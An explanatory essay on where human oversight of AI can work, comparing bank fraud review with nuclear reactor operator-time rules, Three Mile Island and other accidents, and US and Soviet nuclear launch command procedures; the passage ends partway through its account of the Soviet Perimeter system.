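# Where human oversight of AI is feasible and where it is not: comparisons with nuclear command and aviation

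## What human oversight is and what it needs to work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Its best-known form, usually called "human in the loop", is the rule that a person should approve every consequential decision before the system carries it out. Lawmakers and companies have adopted versions of this rule, and many AI products ask users for permission before acting.

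*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, found them generally open to AI in medical and administrative tasks but largely unwilling to have it work without human oversight. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want their government to make human control of AI a priority. There are sensible reasons for this preference. People may be better than software at judging an unusual case or weighing a moral consideration, two hopes of earlier writers collected in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Testing before release also leaves gaps, especially for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh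 and Passi, 2026) notes that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list beforehand everything an agent might do.

The rule also suits sellers of AI. *Humanwashing* (2026) lists the promise of a human in the loop among developers' most popular answers to people who distrust their systems. But the promise is weak if it means only that someone will be there. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the "mere presence" of a human does not amount to meaningful involvement, and asked for reviewers informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

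A bank's fraud filter, for example, is software that scores each payment for signs of fraud, lets most through and blocks the rest. A large bank handles far more payments in a day than its staff could read, so a person cannot approve each one. The bank has to choose which payments analysts see, when they see them, and what power they have to change the result.

### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate" activity in which people try to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that someone has been given the task. A cashier who happens to notice an odd payment is not providing oversight, which begins only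 when the bank assigns and trains people to look. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a bank cannot show that its oversight works by counting reviewers.

The overseer does not have to be the user. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a mental-health chatbot while trained staff watch the conversations for signs of danger. One person can also hold both roles, but the roles may then conflict. For example, an analyst whose main task is to clear the day's payments has a reason not to find problems in them.

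Monitoring means looking for signs of trouble among many normal events, and Gaube and colleagues describe where it can fail. The sign may never reach the analyst. In card fraud, for example, a customer's earlier complaint may be in another department's database. The sign may also appear on the analyst's screen but go unnoticed among forty other alerts. Or the analyst may notice it but misread it, mistaking a string of small test charges on a stolen card for ordinary shopping.

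Intervention ranges from correcting one output to halting or retraining the whole system. It requires a person who is able to act and an action that would still help. For example, an analyst may have the authority to freeze an account after the money has already left the country, or may lack the login permissions to freeze it while doing so would still help.

Gaube and colleagues name three aims for human oversight, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. For example, staff check large transfers by hand when the filter goes down. In error detection, the system keeps running and people look for its mistakes. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone, which requires the analyst to overrule the filter when it is wrong and let its decisions stand when it is right.

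Two numbers measure how well a reviewer does this. The first is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer stops. The second is the number of wrong overrides, which are human interventions that block or reverse a correct action. Suppose the filter is about to let through 10,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent, and an analyst checks them all. If the analyst stops 15 of the 20, the catch rate is 75 percent. If the analyst also stops one in a hundred of the honest payments, there are about 100 wrong overrides, and roughly seven of every eight stopped payments are honest.

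Whether this is good work depends on what the errors cost. If each fraud would lose $2,000 and each wrongly stopped payment costs $20 in staff time and annoyance, the analyst saves $30,000 and costs the bank $2,000, plus wages for the 167 hours it takes to check 10,000 payments at one minute each. If the average fraud is only $100, the analyst saves $1,500 and the bank loses money. The catch rate alone would not show this, since an analyst who stopped every payment would score 100 percent. Wrong overrides also happen in the other direction, as when a persuasive caller talks the analyst into releasing a transfer that the filter correctly blocked. Ditz and colleagues stress that attackers can target overseers too, by deceiving, bribing or threatening them.

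Researchers disagree about how often synergy is achievable. Sterz and colleagues report that critics see little evidence that people and AI systems can reliably combine their abilities in this way. They also find it odd that an organization often adopts an AI system because it expects better decisions than its staff make, and then appoints the staff to correct it. But they also cite operators who caught machine errors, and designs that divide the work better. In one design, the system produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person picks among them. A fraud filter built like this would send analysts only the payments it could not classify, which would save them time, but they would not see the mistakes it made confidently.

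### In the loop, on the loop, before and after

Writers sometimes use "human in the loop" for any process that involves a person. In the strict sense, the system cannot act until a person approves the action, as when an analyst must release every transfer above $10,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, but warns that reviewers start rubber-stamping when the volume is high. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Commission's guidelines describe human in the loop as a capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which in many cases is neither possible nor desirable.

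With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a payment filter approves or blocks each payment immediately, while an analyst monitors a dashboard and freezes accounts that look suspicious. This keeps the speed of automation, but it depends on the person staying alert through long, uneventful stretches. It also needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, because a customer's first holiday abroad can produce unusual payments that are all legitimate.

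People can also exercise oversight before a system runs. Limits set in advance restrict what the system can do without a new human decision. A bank, for example, might cap transfers to a payee whom the customer added in the past day. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the examples of automatic flight guidance in aircraft, which has specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions for its use, and medical infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges. Such limits work at any speed and aren't affected by fatigue. However, somebody must have foreseen the danger, and a thief who learns of the bank's cap can send ten transfers just below it.

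Finally, people can review the record afterwards. Manheim and Homewood observe that banks catch some fraud as it happens and some only later, in time to reverse the payment. Such review does little for the individual case when the harm is permanent, but it can reveal patterns that no single decision shows. For example, it might show that the filter has begun to block honest customers from one neighborhood far more often than those from other neighborhoods. Gaube and colleagues treat this work as a separate layer of oversight, in which developers and managers watch results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

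Manheim and Homewood use these differences in timing to separate oversight from control, which policy documents often treat as the same thing. They define control as operational measures that act before or during an event to prevent a failure. Oversight either belongs to management and policy or comes after the event, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. An auditor who reads Friday's transfers on Monday has oversight of them but no control. The cap on new payees counts as control even when nobody is watching. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight covers both, since it includes intervention. The narrower distinction is still useful because it shows that oversight meant to prevent harm has to connect to some means of control, since an overseer without one can only watch the harm happen.

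Most organizations will need a mixture of oversight arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends individual approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people, with lighter supervision elsewhere. The practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) regard a human in the loop as today's default, and many expect a move to a human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. Some financial regulators already doubt that having a human in the loop is as valuable as its reputation suggests. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. Accountability gives a bank a reason to choose its safeguards well, but the bank still has to work out which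 ones will be effective.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only if they can change the outcome (causal power), know enough to see what to do (epistemic access), can control their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to do the job (fitting intentions).

Human oversight needs enough time. A person must be able to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act between the first sign that action is needed and the point when the harm can no longer be prevented. If a bank transfer becomes irreversible after ten seconds, an analyst who needs four minutes to check it cannot prevent the customer's loss.

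The analyst also needs evidence, and some of it should be independent, meaning that it does not come through the system under review. If the screen shows only a low risk score and the filter's reasons for it, the analyst has nothing to check them against. A phone call to the customer would provide independent evidence.

Competence means knowing the task and how the system fails. A new employee who has never seen an invoice scam might approve a $40,000 payment because the supplier's name is right, without thinking to ask why the account number has changed. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition because it matters through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to have the knowledge and to use the power well.

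Overseers have to stay attentive until a rare bad case arrives. An analyst who has agreed with the filter three hundred times in a row clicks through the next alert, even though this time the filter is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, makes this more likely. Sterz and colleagues explain that the bias grows with the quality of the system, since it is reasonable to turn to other work when the machine is nearly always right. So improving the filter may make the bank's analysts less watchful. One possible remedy is to have analysts judge a payment before they see its score, though this takes more time.

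Overseers also need the authority to change the outcome, because meeting the other requirements is useless without it. The plainest failure is when an analyst marks a payment as fraud but an overnight program sends it anyway. Organizations can produce the same effect by requiring analysts to justify in writing every payment they hold but none that they release. Gaube and colleagues warn that an overseer with responsibility but no means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control, and may become the scapegoat when something goes wrong.

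Having more of one of these requirements does not make up for lacking another. For example, better training does not help an analyst who has only ten seconds to decide.

Suppose the bank stages a suspicious transfer and an experienced analyst freezes the account in time. The drill shows that the freeze is feasible, but not that it is reliable. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to what reactor staff do by hand during a fire, distinguishes the two. An action is feasible if it has been shown to be possible within the time available, and reliable if different people can also repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions. In the guide's example, an action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible but not shown to be reliable. A fraud team with that record would lose the money in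 two cases out of three. To call the freeze reliable, the bank would have to test it with the night shift, with new staff, and on the busiest shopping day of the year.

Manheim and Homewood ask developers and users of AI for a similar kind of proof. They argue that somebody has to name the risk and explain why this particular person, in this position, can deal with it. Stating that there is a human in the loop does not, in their view, demonstrate meaningful supervision. Whether supervision is meaningful is also a legal question, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

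### Why reactors, nuclear command and aviation

Engineers and governments have spent decades deciding which actions to assign to people and which to machines. In 1978 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* addressed how much time an operator must have before a plant may rely on a manual safety action instead of an automatic one. Aircraft designers have had to decide when pilots should follow an automatic warning and when they should overrule it. Nuclear-armed states have had to decide who may order a launch and how far that person should trust a computer's report of an attack.

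Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of keeping a human in the loop of today's AI agents partly to aviation, where the human's job is to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where it is to authorize a grave act. Someone who guards against accidents must notice trouble quickly, while someone who authorizes an attack needs good evidence and the authority to refuse. AI products often give both jobs to the same user in the same permission prompt.

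The comparison holds better for the human overseers than for the machines they oversee. A person takes about as long to read an unfamiliar alarm in a bank as in a control room. But while a reactor's designers can list the valves an operator may have to close by hand, nobody can list the actions an overseer may have to take when an AI agent has access to a bank's systems.

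## Nuclear reactors: when safety may depend on an operator

Nuclear regulators let a plant's safety depend on its operators only when the operators will have time to work out what has gone wrong. If a fault would develop too quickly for that, regulators require equipment that starts automatically.

### The first minutes of a fault

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the same water keeps the fuel from overheating. A broken pipe or a failed pump disrupts this cooling. When sensors detect the change, the plant's protection system inserts control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds.

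After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive material left by fission is still decaying. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, decay supplies roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 40 an hour later. Without water to carry this heat away, the fuel eventually melts. After the largest pipe break that designers plan for, the core can lose most of its water in about half a minute, and emergency cooling has to begin refilling it almost at once. After a small leak, there may be hours to respond.

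In the control room, one fault can set off dozens of alarms, most of them triggered by its side effects. The operators have to identify the fault from these alarms, choose a procedure and carry it out. After a large pipe break, the fuel would begin to overheat before they had finished reading the alarms, so shutdown and emergency cooling start automatically.

### The 30-minute rule

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically and work without human help during fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. A plant's safety case, the owner's written argument that the plant is safe, should not rely on any operator action for about the first half hour.

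The figure is meant to make companies build automatic systems with enough capacity, for example with enough cooling water in the tanks that nobody has to add more early on. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes right after a fault begins, when they are stressed and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. The risk falls as they get time to think. The figure does not come from a study of how long operators need, which ONR notes would vary by event and plant.

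The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has nearly the same rule for reactors, but it counts the half hour from the event that causes the fault. ONR counts it from when the plant's instruments show the operator that a safety system is needed. These are often the same moment, but if a leak goes undetected for ten minutes, WENRA's half hour ends 30 minutes after the leak began and ONR's ends after 40. ONR's rule guarantees the operator a full half hour after learning that something is wrong. WENRA accepts earlier actions if the plant's owner justifies them, writes clear procedures for them and has crews practice them regularly in a full simulator.

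The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose standards ONR uses as a benchmark, tells analysts not to count on the operators until a cautious minimum time has passed. Its example is 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant. ONR has no 60-minute rule of its own. When the control room sends someone to a valve, ONR expects the analyst to allow at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus the time to pass on the instruction, walk there and do the work.

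Suppose a backup pump has to start within 50 minutes of the first alarm. The crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan a response, and 6 more to start the pump, so they would probably finish at minute 18. However, the safety case may not be based on them beginning to start the pump before minute 30, which means a finish at minute 36 with 14 minutes to spare. If the pump had to start by minute 25, the designer of a new plant would normally have to make it automatic, even though most crews could start it by hand in time. For an older plant that cannot meet the rule, ONR will consider relying on the operators if the owner shows that the crew has time to spare and explains why automation is not reasonably practicable.

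Operators also must not be able to cancel a correct safety action. As long as the protection system is signaling a need for cooling, and the cooling is working, nobody should be able to turn it off or down during the first 30 minutes. During that time, operators may start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or step in if it fails.

ONR allows exceptions where there is little to diagnose. A crane driver whose load starts to slip is already at the controls and gets a clear signal, and the safe response is always to stop. A safety case can credit this driver with acting in much less than half an hour. The guide also warns that time is never the only influence on how well people perform, and may not be the most important one. Half an hour does little to help an operator who has a confusing display or a poor procedure.

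### Testing a manual action

The 30-minute rule sets when a safety case may begin to rely on people, but the owner must still show that they will succeed. In its 2007 guide NUREG-1852, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained how to show this for manual actions during a fire. The distinction between feasible and reliable actions comes from that guide.

The guide has its origins in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups. The NRC then required plants to keep such cables apart, for example with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Years later, its inspectors found that some plants had not installed the required protection and instead planned to send workers to operate valves and breakers by hand. The NRC had not approved these plans but accepted that some might be safe, so its staff needed a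 way to tell which ones were.

Engineers first calculate how much time workers have to act, based on the behavior of the fire and the reactor. They then estimate how long the action would take, including the time to confirm the fire, find the right procedure, brief the workers, collect keys and radios, walk to the equipment, operate it, and check that it responded. The action is feasible if it fits within the time available, allowing for uncertainty about how fast the fire develops.

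Showing that the action is reliable takes more evidence. The workers need instruments that the fire cannot disable and that show when to act and whether the action worked. They also need working radios, breathable air, a clear route in and out, and training on a written procedure. Every shift must have enough of these workers, not counting anyone who would be fighting the fire.

At least one established crew, chosen at random, then has to carry out the action in a timed test. To keep the test from being too easy, a panel of experts that advised the NRC said plants should not pick the most recently trained crew or let it rehearse, and should have the workers start as far from the equipment as they might reasonably be. If the crew takes too long, the plant can shorten the route, store tools beside the valve or assign more people. If the crew is still too slow, the plant has to rely on something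 else, such as fire barriers.

Even an honestly run drill leaves out things like smoke, a jammed door or a frightened colleague. The panel met in 2004 to estimate how much time these would add. In one of its exercises, a fire threatens the pumps and valves that supply cooling water. Two workers report to the control room and then go to separate parts of the plant, where one disconnects electrical breakers and the other closes a valve. This takes 24 minutes in an imagined drill. The six panelists' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about closing the valve, which takes 4 minutes in the drill. They estimated that it would take between 5 and 14 minutes in a real fire, when there might be water on the floor.

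In a harder version, three valves had already closed by mistake and the workers had to reopen them. The panel expected the work, which took 32 minutes in the drill, to take 43 to 60 minutes in this version. After adding some time for workers to notice and correct their own errors, it concluded that they should have at least twice the time measured in the drill.

This factor of two is based on judgment. The organizers had looked for data on how long such actions take in real fires and found none they could use. The NRC later dropped the regulation it had convened the panel for. The guide states that a factor of two is not always required, and that a short justification is enough for a simple task when hours are available. If a crew has only tens of minutes for a complicated task, the guide says this method may be unable to show that the action is reliable.

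### How the chance of failure falls with time

Analysts of human reliability can also estimate how likely a crew is to respond too late. A common formula is:

P(no response) = 1 − Φ[ln(T/T½)/σ]

P(no response) is the probability that the crew has not responded within the available time, T. T½ is the median response time, ln is the natural logarithm, and σ (sigma) measures how widely crews' response times vary on a logarithmic scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the value in brackets into the share of crews that respond in time. If carrying out the response takes several minutes, the analyst first subtracts them from T.

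Suppose, for illustration, that the median response time is 5 minutes and σ is 0.7, so about two-thirds of crews respond in 2.5 to 10 minutes. If 6 minutes are available, T/T½ is 1.2 and its natural logarithm is 0.18. Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.26, and Φ(0.26) is 0.60, so about 40 percent of crews would respond too late. With 10 minutes available, 16 percent would be too late, and with 30 minutes, 0.5 percent.

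In the 6-minute case, an average crew would therefore have a minute to spare, but the arrangement would still fail two times in five. The failure rate also depends on how widely crews' times vary. If σ were 1.0, about 3.7 percent of crews would miss even the 30-minute limit, seven times as many as with the original σ.

The formula also shows that the safety margin from the panel's factor of two depends on how much response times vary between crews. When the time available is twice the median response time, 16 percent of crews are late if σ is 0.7, but only 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Doubling is therefore a comfortable margin for a practiced task with a written procedure, which different crews perform at similar speeds, but much less so for a puzzling fault that some crews recognize at once and others don't.

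This calculation covers only whether a crew responds in time, so a crew that acts quickly on a wrong diagnosis counts as a success.

### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

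The control panel light for this valve went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light depended only on the electrical command to the valve, so it would have gone out whether or not the valve moved.

About two minutes into the accident, low pressure triggered emergency cooling, and pumps began forcing water into the reactor as designed. The operators were watching the water level rise in the pressurizer, a connected tank that uses a cushion of steam to keep the reactor's pressure steady. Their training had emphasized the danger of letting this tank fill completely, so they took the rising level to mean that the reactor had too much water. It actually had too little, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank. Within a few minutes, the operators had shut off one emergency pump and throttled the flow from another. The core later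 boiled partly dry and about half of it melted, although the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

More time alone would not have solved this problem. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours while the operators looked for explanations that fitted a full reactor. They had some independent evidence that it wasn't full. The pressure was low, for example, and the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but they blamed the heat on a leak they already knew about. A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had someone close a second valve in the same pipe, which stopped the loss of water.

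The kind of lock ONR now expects would have kept the emergency pumps running at full flow while the protection signal lasted. The operators would still have been wrong about the valve, but their mistake would have done much less damage. But a lock also holds when the signal is false and the operators are right to want the pumps off. That's why ONR's rule protects only a "correct" safety action, and why ONR wants operators to be able to see directly whether a safety system is needed and whether it has worked.

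### Faults the designers did not foresee

The Browns Ferry fire suggests that reactors would not be safer with nobody in the control room, even if Three Mile Island seems to show that they would. The fire began when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set light to the foam around some cables. The designers had provided backups for the emergency cooling but had not expected one fire to disable so many of them. The operators of Unit 1 lowered the pressure in the reactor and kept the fuel covered with water by using pumps that were not part of the emergency cooling system, including one that normally supplied the control rods' drive mechanism.

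Workers at the Fukushima Daini plant in Japan did something similar in 2011, after a tsunami flooded the equipment that carried heat from its reactors to the sea. They laid about nine kilometers of heavy cable, largely by hand, to power the pumps that still worked, and all four reactors reached a safe shutdown. At the neighboring Fukushima Daiichi plant, crews improvised with fire engines and car batteries, but three reactors melted down.

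Improvised rescues are feasible but not reliable, in NUREG-1852's terms. A safety case can't depend on them, because operators can't run timed drills of a response that nobody has thought of yet. ONR is wary of claims that operators will act early in a severe accident, since their only experience of one comes from exercises and perhaps limited simulator sessions. But a plant can keep such rescues possible at modest cost, with valves that people can also turn by hand, gauges that work without the main power supply, and staff who understand the whole plant as well as its procedures.

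Automatic systems are better at handling fast faults that engineers have analyzed in advance, while people are more useful when a fault is slow and nobody has analyzed it. The half hour of automatic protection deals with the fast faults and gives operators time to recognize a new one.

### AI and reactors with few operators

Artificial intelligence has reached the nuclear industry quickly. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on the safety of human-AI teams, Bye (2026) recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together, whereas now even regulators embrace AI. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon began offering an AI assistant to commercial plants in the United States (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). Regulators are also studying uses closer to the control room. In one international project, experts worked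 through a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026).

The NRC has not written a separate set of rules for AI. It compared its regulations and more than 500 guidance documents with possible uses of AI and concluded in 2024 that they were generally sufficient, with some areas to clarify. It still held that view in November 2026. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes an agency official as saying that matters become "a little more nuanced" when the agency has to verify that an AI system's output can be explained. This qualification is serious for a control room, because an AI monitor that reported "relief valve closed" without showing which measurements it had used would put operators in much the same position as the light at Three Mile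 Island did.

A larger change concerns reactors designed to need no operator in an emergency. On March 30, 2026, the NRC published Part 53, a licensing rule that the think tank American Action Forum (2026) calls the first of its kind in decades. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule creates a category of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities," plants whose owners can show that the plants would meet the safety criteria in an accident without any human action. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the test as no reliance on people for core safety functions. Such plants may employ operators under a general license, whereas older rules require the NRC to license each operator individually.

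If a plant can be safe for half an hour without its operators, as under the 30-minute rule, a small and simple enough one might be safe without them indefinitely. A very small reactor produces much less decay heat, and some designs can lose it through the vessel walls without pumps. Safety in such a design comes from physics and from limits set in advance, and does not require AI.

The NRC went further on May 1, 2026, when it proposed a rule for microreactors and other reactors whose accidents would have limited consequences, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). *Proposed Part 57* would let companies apply to run these reactors remotely or autonomously and to place them within population centers. Where operator action is not critical to safety, companies could also propose their own programs for ensuring that staff are fit for duty. POWER Magazine adds that a single licensed operator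 could oversee a whole fleet. Some of the existing guidance needs updating. Nuclear Engineering International notes that current guides explain how to keep control-room air breathable, and suggests that for autonomous plants they might concentrate on protecting the equipment.

Remote operation is still at an early stage. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University were the first in the United States to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, as an experiment. Adjusting power in normal operation is much easier than handling an accident. For the proposed fleets, the analysis showing that each reactor stays safe when nobody acts will be more important evidence, and the NRC will have to judge it quickly. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from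 agency projects* (2026) notes that President Trump ordered the agency in May 2025 to finish approving new designs within 18 months, and that critics accused the administration of reducing the agency's independence.

That analysis can cover only faults that somebody has thought of, so the remote operator remains the backup for the rest. Suppose one person supervises ten microreactors, and each needs 20 minutes of attention once a month. This is normally an easy job, but if a storm or a software error affects all ten at once, the operator takes three hours to get to the last reactor. That delay would be acceptable if each reactor could safely go a day without attention, but dangerous if the operator had only an hour to respond to the unforeseen fault.

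## Nuclear launch orders: a human decision under a short deadline

A reactor's designers can let a machine act first because a mistaken shutdown does little more than interrupt electricity generation. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can call the missiles back. The United States therefore leaves the decision to one person, the president. During an attack, the president might have less time to think than the UK's nuclear regulator allows a reactor operator.

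### From detection to launch

The deadline is shortest for a launch under attack, in which the United States fires after detecting an incoming strike and before the warheads land. The United States would have to hurry because Russia knows the locations of the 400 or so Minuteman missiles in silos on the northern plains and could destroy many of them on the ground.

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine near the American coast might take 15. The exact procedure for ordering a launch is secret, but former officers have described it, including Bruce Blair, who served on a Minuteman launch crew and later studied nuclear command.

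Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines about a minute after launch. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command then have about three minutes to report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars can later confirm the satellites' warning by a different physical method, which matters because early-warning systems have produced false alarms.

If the threat looks real, a command center connects the president to senior advisers and commanders by secure telephone. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options, perhaps in under a minute. A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase with the same options on paper. The president can reject them all, or choose one and prove his or her identity by reading out a code from a card.

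The command center encodes the president's choice in a short message and sends it to the launch crews. They compare its codes with codes from their own safes, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Blair estimates that silo missiles could launch about 5 minutes after the president's decision and submarine missiles after about 15, because submarine crews have more preparations to make.

The table combines these estimates, based on the assumptions that the president joins the call at minute 8 and that the silo missiles should have launched five minutes before the first warheads arrive.

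| Minutes after the enemy launch | Attack from Russian silos | Attack from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Officers give a first assessment | 4 | 4 |
| President joins the conference | 8 | 8 |
| Last moment to order the silo missiles to launch | 20 | 5 |
| Silo missiles leave | 25 | 10 |
| First warheads arrive | 30 | 15 |

In the first case, the president has 12 minutes for the briefing, any questions and the decision. In the second, the deadline passes three minutes before the president joins the call, and even with no safety margin the president would have only two minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

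American submarines at sea do not face this deadline, because an enemy cannot reliably find them. Even if the order came the next day, their missiles could leave 15 minutes later.

### What the safeguards prevent

The two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman launch center, two officers must turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch center normally must send the same command, so even two officers who conspired could not easily start a war.

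Coded locks protect against people who have a weapon but no orders to use it. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied soldiers had close access to some of them. Without the right code, the weapon won't arm, and some designs disable themselves after several wrong guesses. Since the late 1990s, submarine crews have also needed a code from outside the vessel to open the safe that holds a launch key. These locks work only if the codes stay secret. Blair said that for years the Air Force had set the Minuteman launch code to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

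Authentication protects against forged orders. The president's card lets the command center confirm that the right person is speaking, and the codes in the crews' safes let the crews confirm that the message came from the command center.

All of these safeguards test only whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

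The president may consult advisers but does not need their agreement, and the secretary of defense has no veto. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, and the head of Strategic Command said publicly in 2017 that he would do so. But military lawyers review the standard options in advance, and underground launch crews receive codes without being told the reasons for the order. A refusal is therefore plausible only from a senior official on the call who thinks the president is making a terrible mistake and is prepared to say so within minutes.

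### Why a person decides, and on what evidence

Human approval suits the decision to launch nuclear weapons unusually well. Presidents face it so rarely that approval fatigue, the loss of attention from approving many harmless requests, cannot set in. A launch is irreversible, so reviewing it afterwards would be useless. The decision is also political, because someone has to judge whether an attack was deliberate and whether retaliating would end the war or widen it. There is no record of past nuclear wars to learn the right response from, and a president at least answers to the public for that judgment.

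A president has the power to order a launch but much less knowledge of what is happening. Everything he or she learns has passed through sensors and software, then through officers who summarize it. Planners wrote the launch options in peacetime for wars they imagined, and a president with ten minutes left can hardly ask for a new one.

AI could make this dependence worse. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that algorithms may write the menus of responses that commanders receive, and that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions whether human control means much when the person relies on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that nobody can keep pace without it.

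New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a case for an AI adviser by comparing it with the present arrangement, in which a president has a few minutes to decide. Such a tool might estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several tailored options, which no human staff could do in that time. The resulting decision could still be worse than one made over days with experienced advisers, but a president under attack wouldn't have that option. The comparison is fair, though it assumes that the tool's estimates are good. Nobody can test them against real nuclear wars, and the president would have no time to check them.

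The extent of AI use in nuclear command is unclear. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that it is a lower priority for the Pentagon than AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work. But Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, reports that the head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analyzing large streams of data. Both accounts can be true, because software that sorts intelligence can influence what a president believes without being part of the launch system.

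### Gaining time by waiting

The most direct remedy is to stop planning to launch on warning. The United States would wait until warheads had exploded, then retaliate with its surviving forces. If the warning was false, the president would have lost nothing by waiting.

If the warning of an attack was true, the United States could lose most of its silo missiles by waiting. In recent years these have carried about 400 of the roughly 1,700 deployed US warheads. An American missile submarine typically carries about 90, and several are at sea at any time, so an attacker could still expect devastating retaliation.

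Defenders of launch under attack reply that the option makes a first strike look hopeless, because the attacker might hit only empty silos. They also worry that an attack on Washington would kill the president and cut communications before anyone gave an order. That danger is serious, but it is a reason to invest in airborne command posts, sturdier radio links and a clear line of succession, which would be useful whether or not the silos survived. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning but to keep the option.

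A president can let the first half hour pass without making a decision because submarines hidden in the ocean could still retaliate afterward. Automatic cooling gives a reactor crew similar time, but the president's ability to wait doesn't depend on a machine acting.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders also feared that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. They built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to retaliate even then, and it entered service in the mid-1980s. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on command systems and spoke about them after the Cold War.

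By his account, the system was normally dormant and the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire special command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. In a 1984 test, a radio order from a command rocket launched a missile at a distant site.

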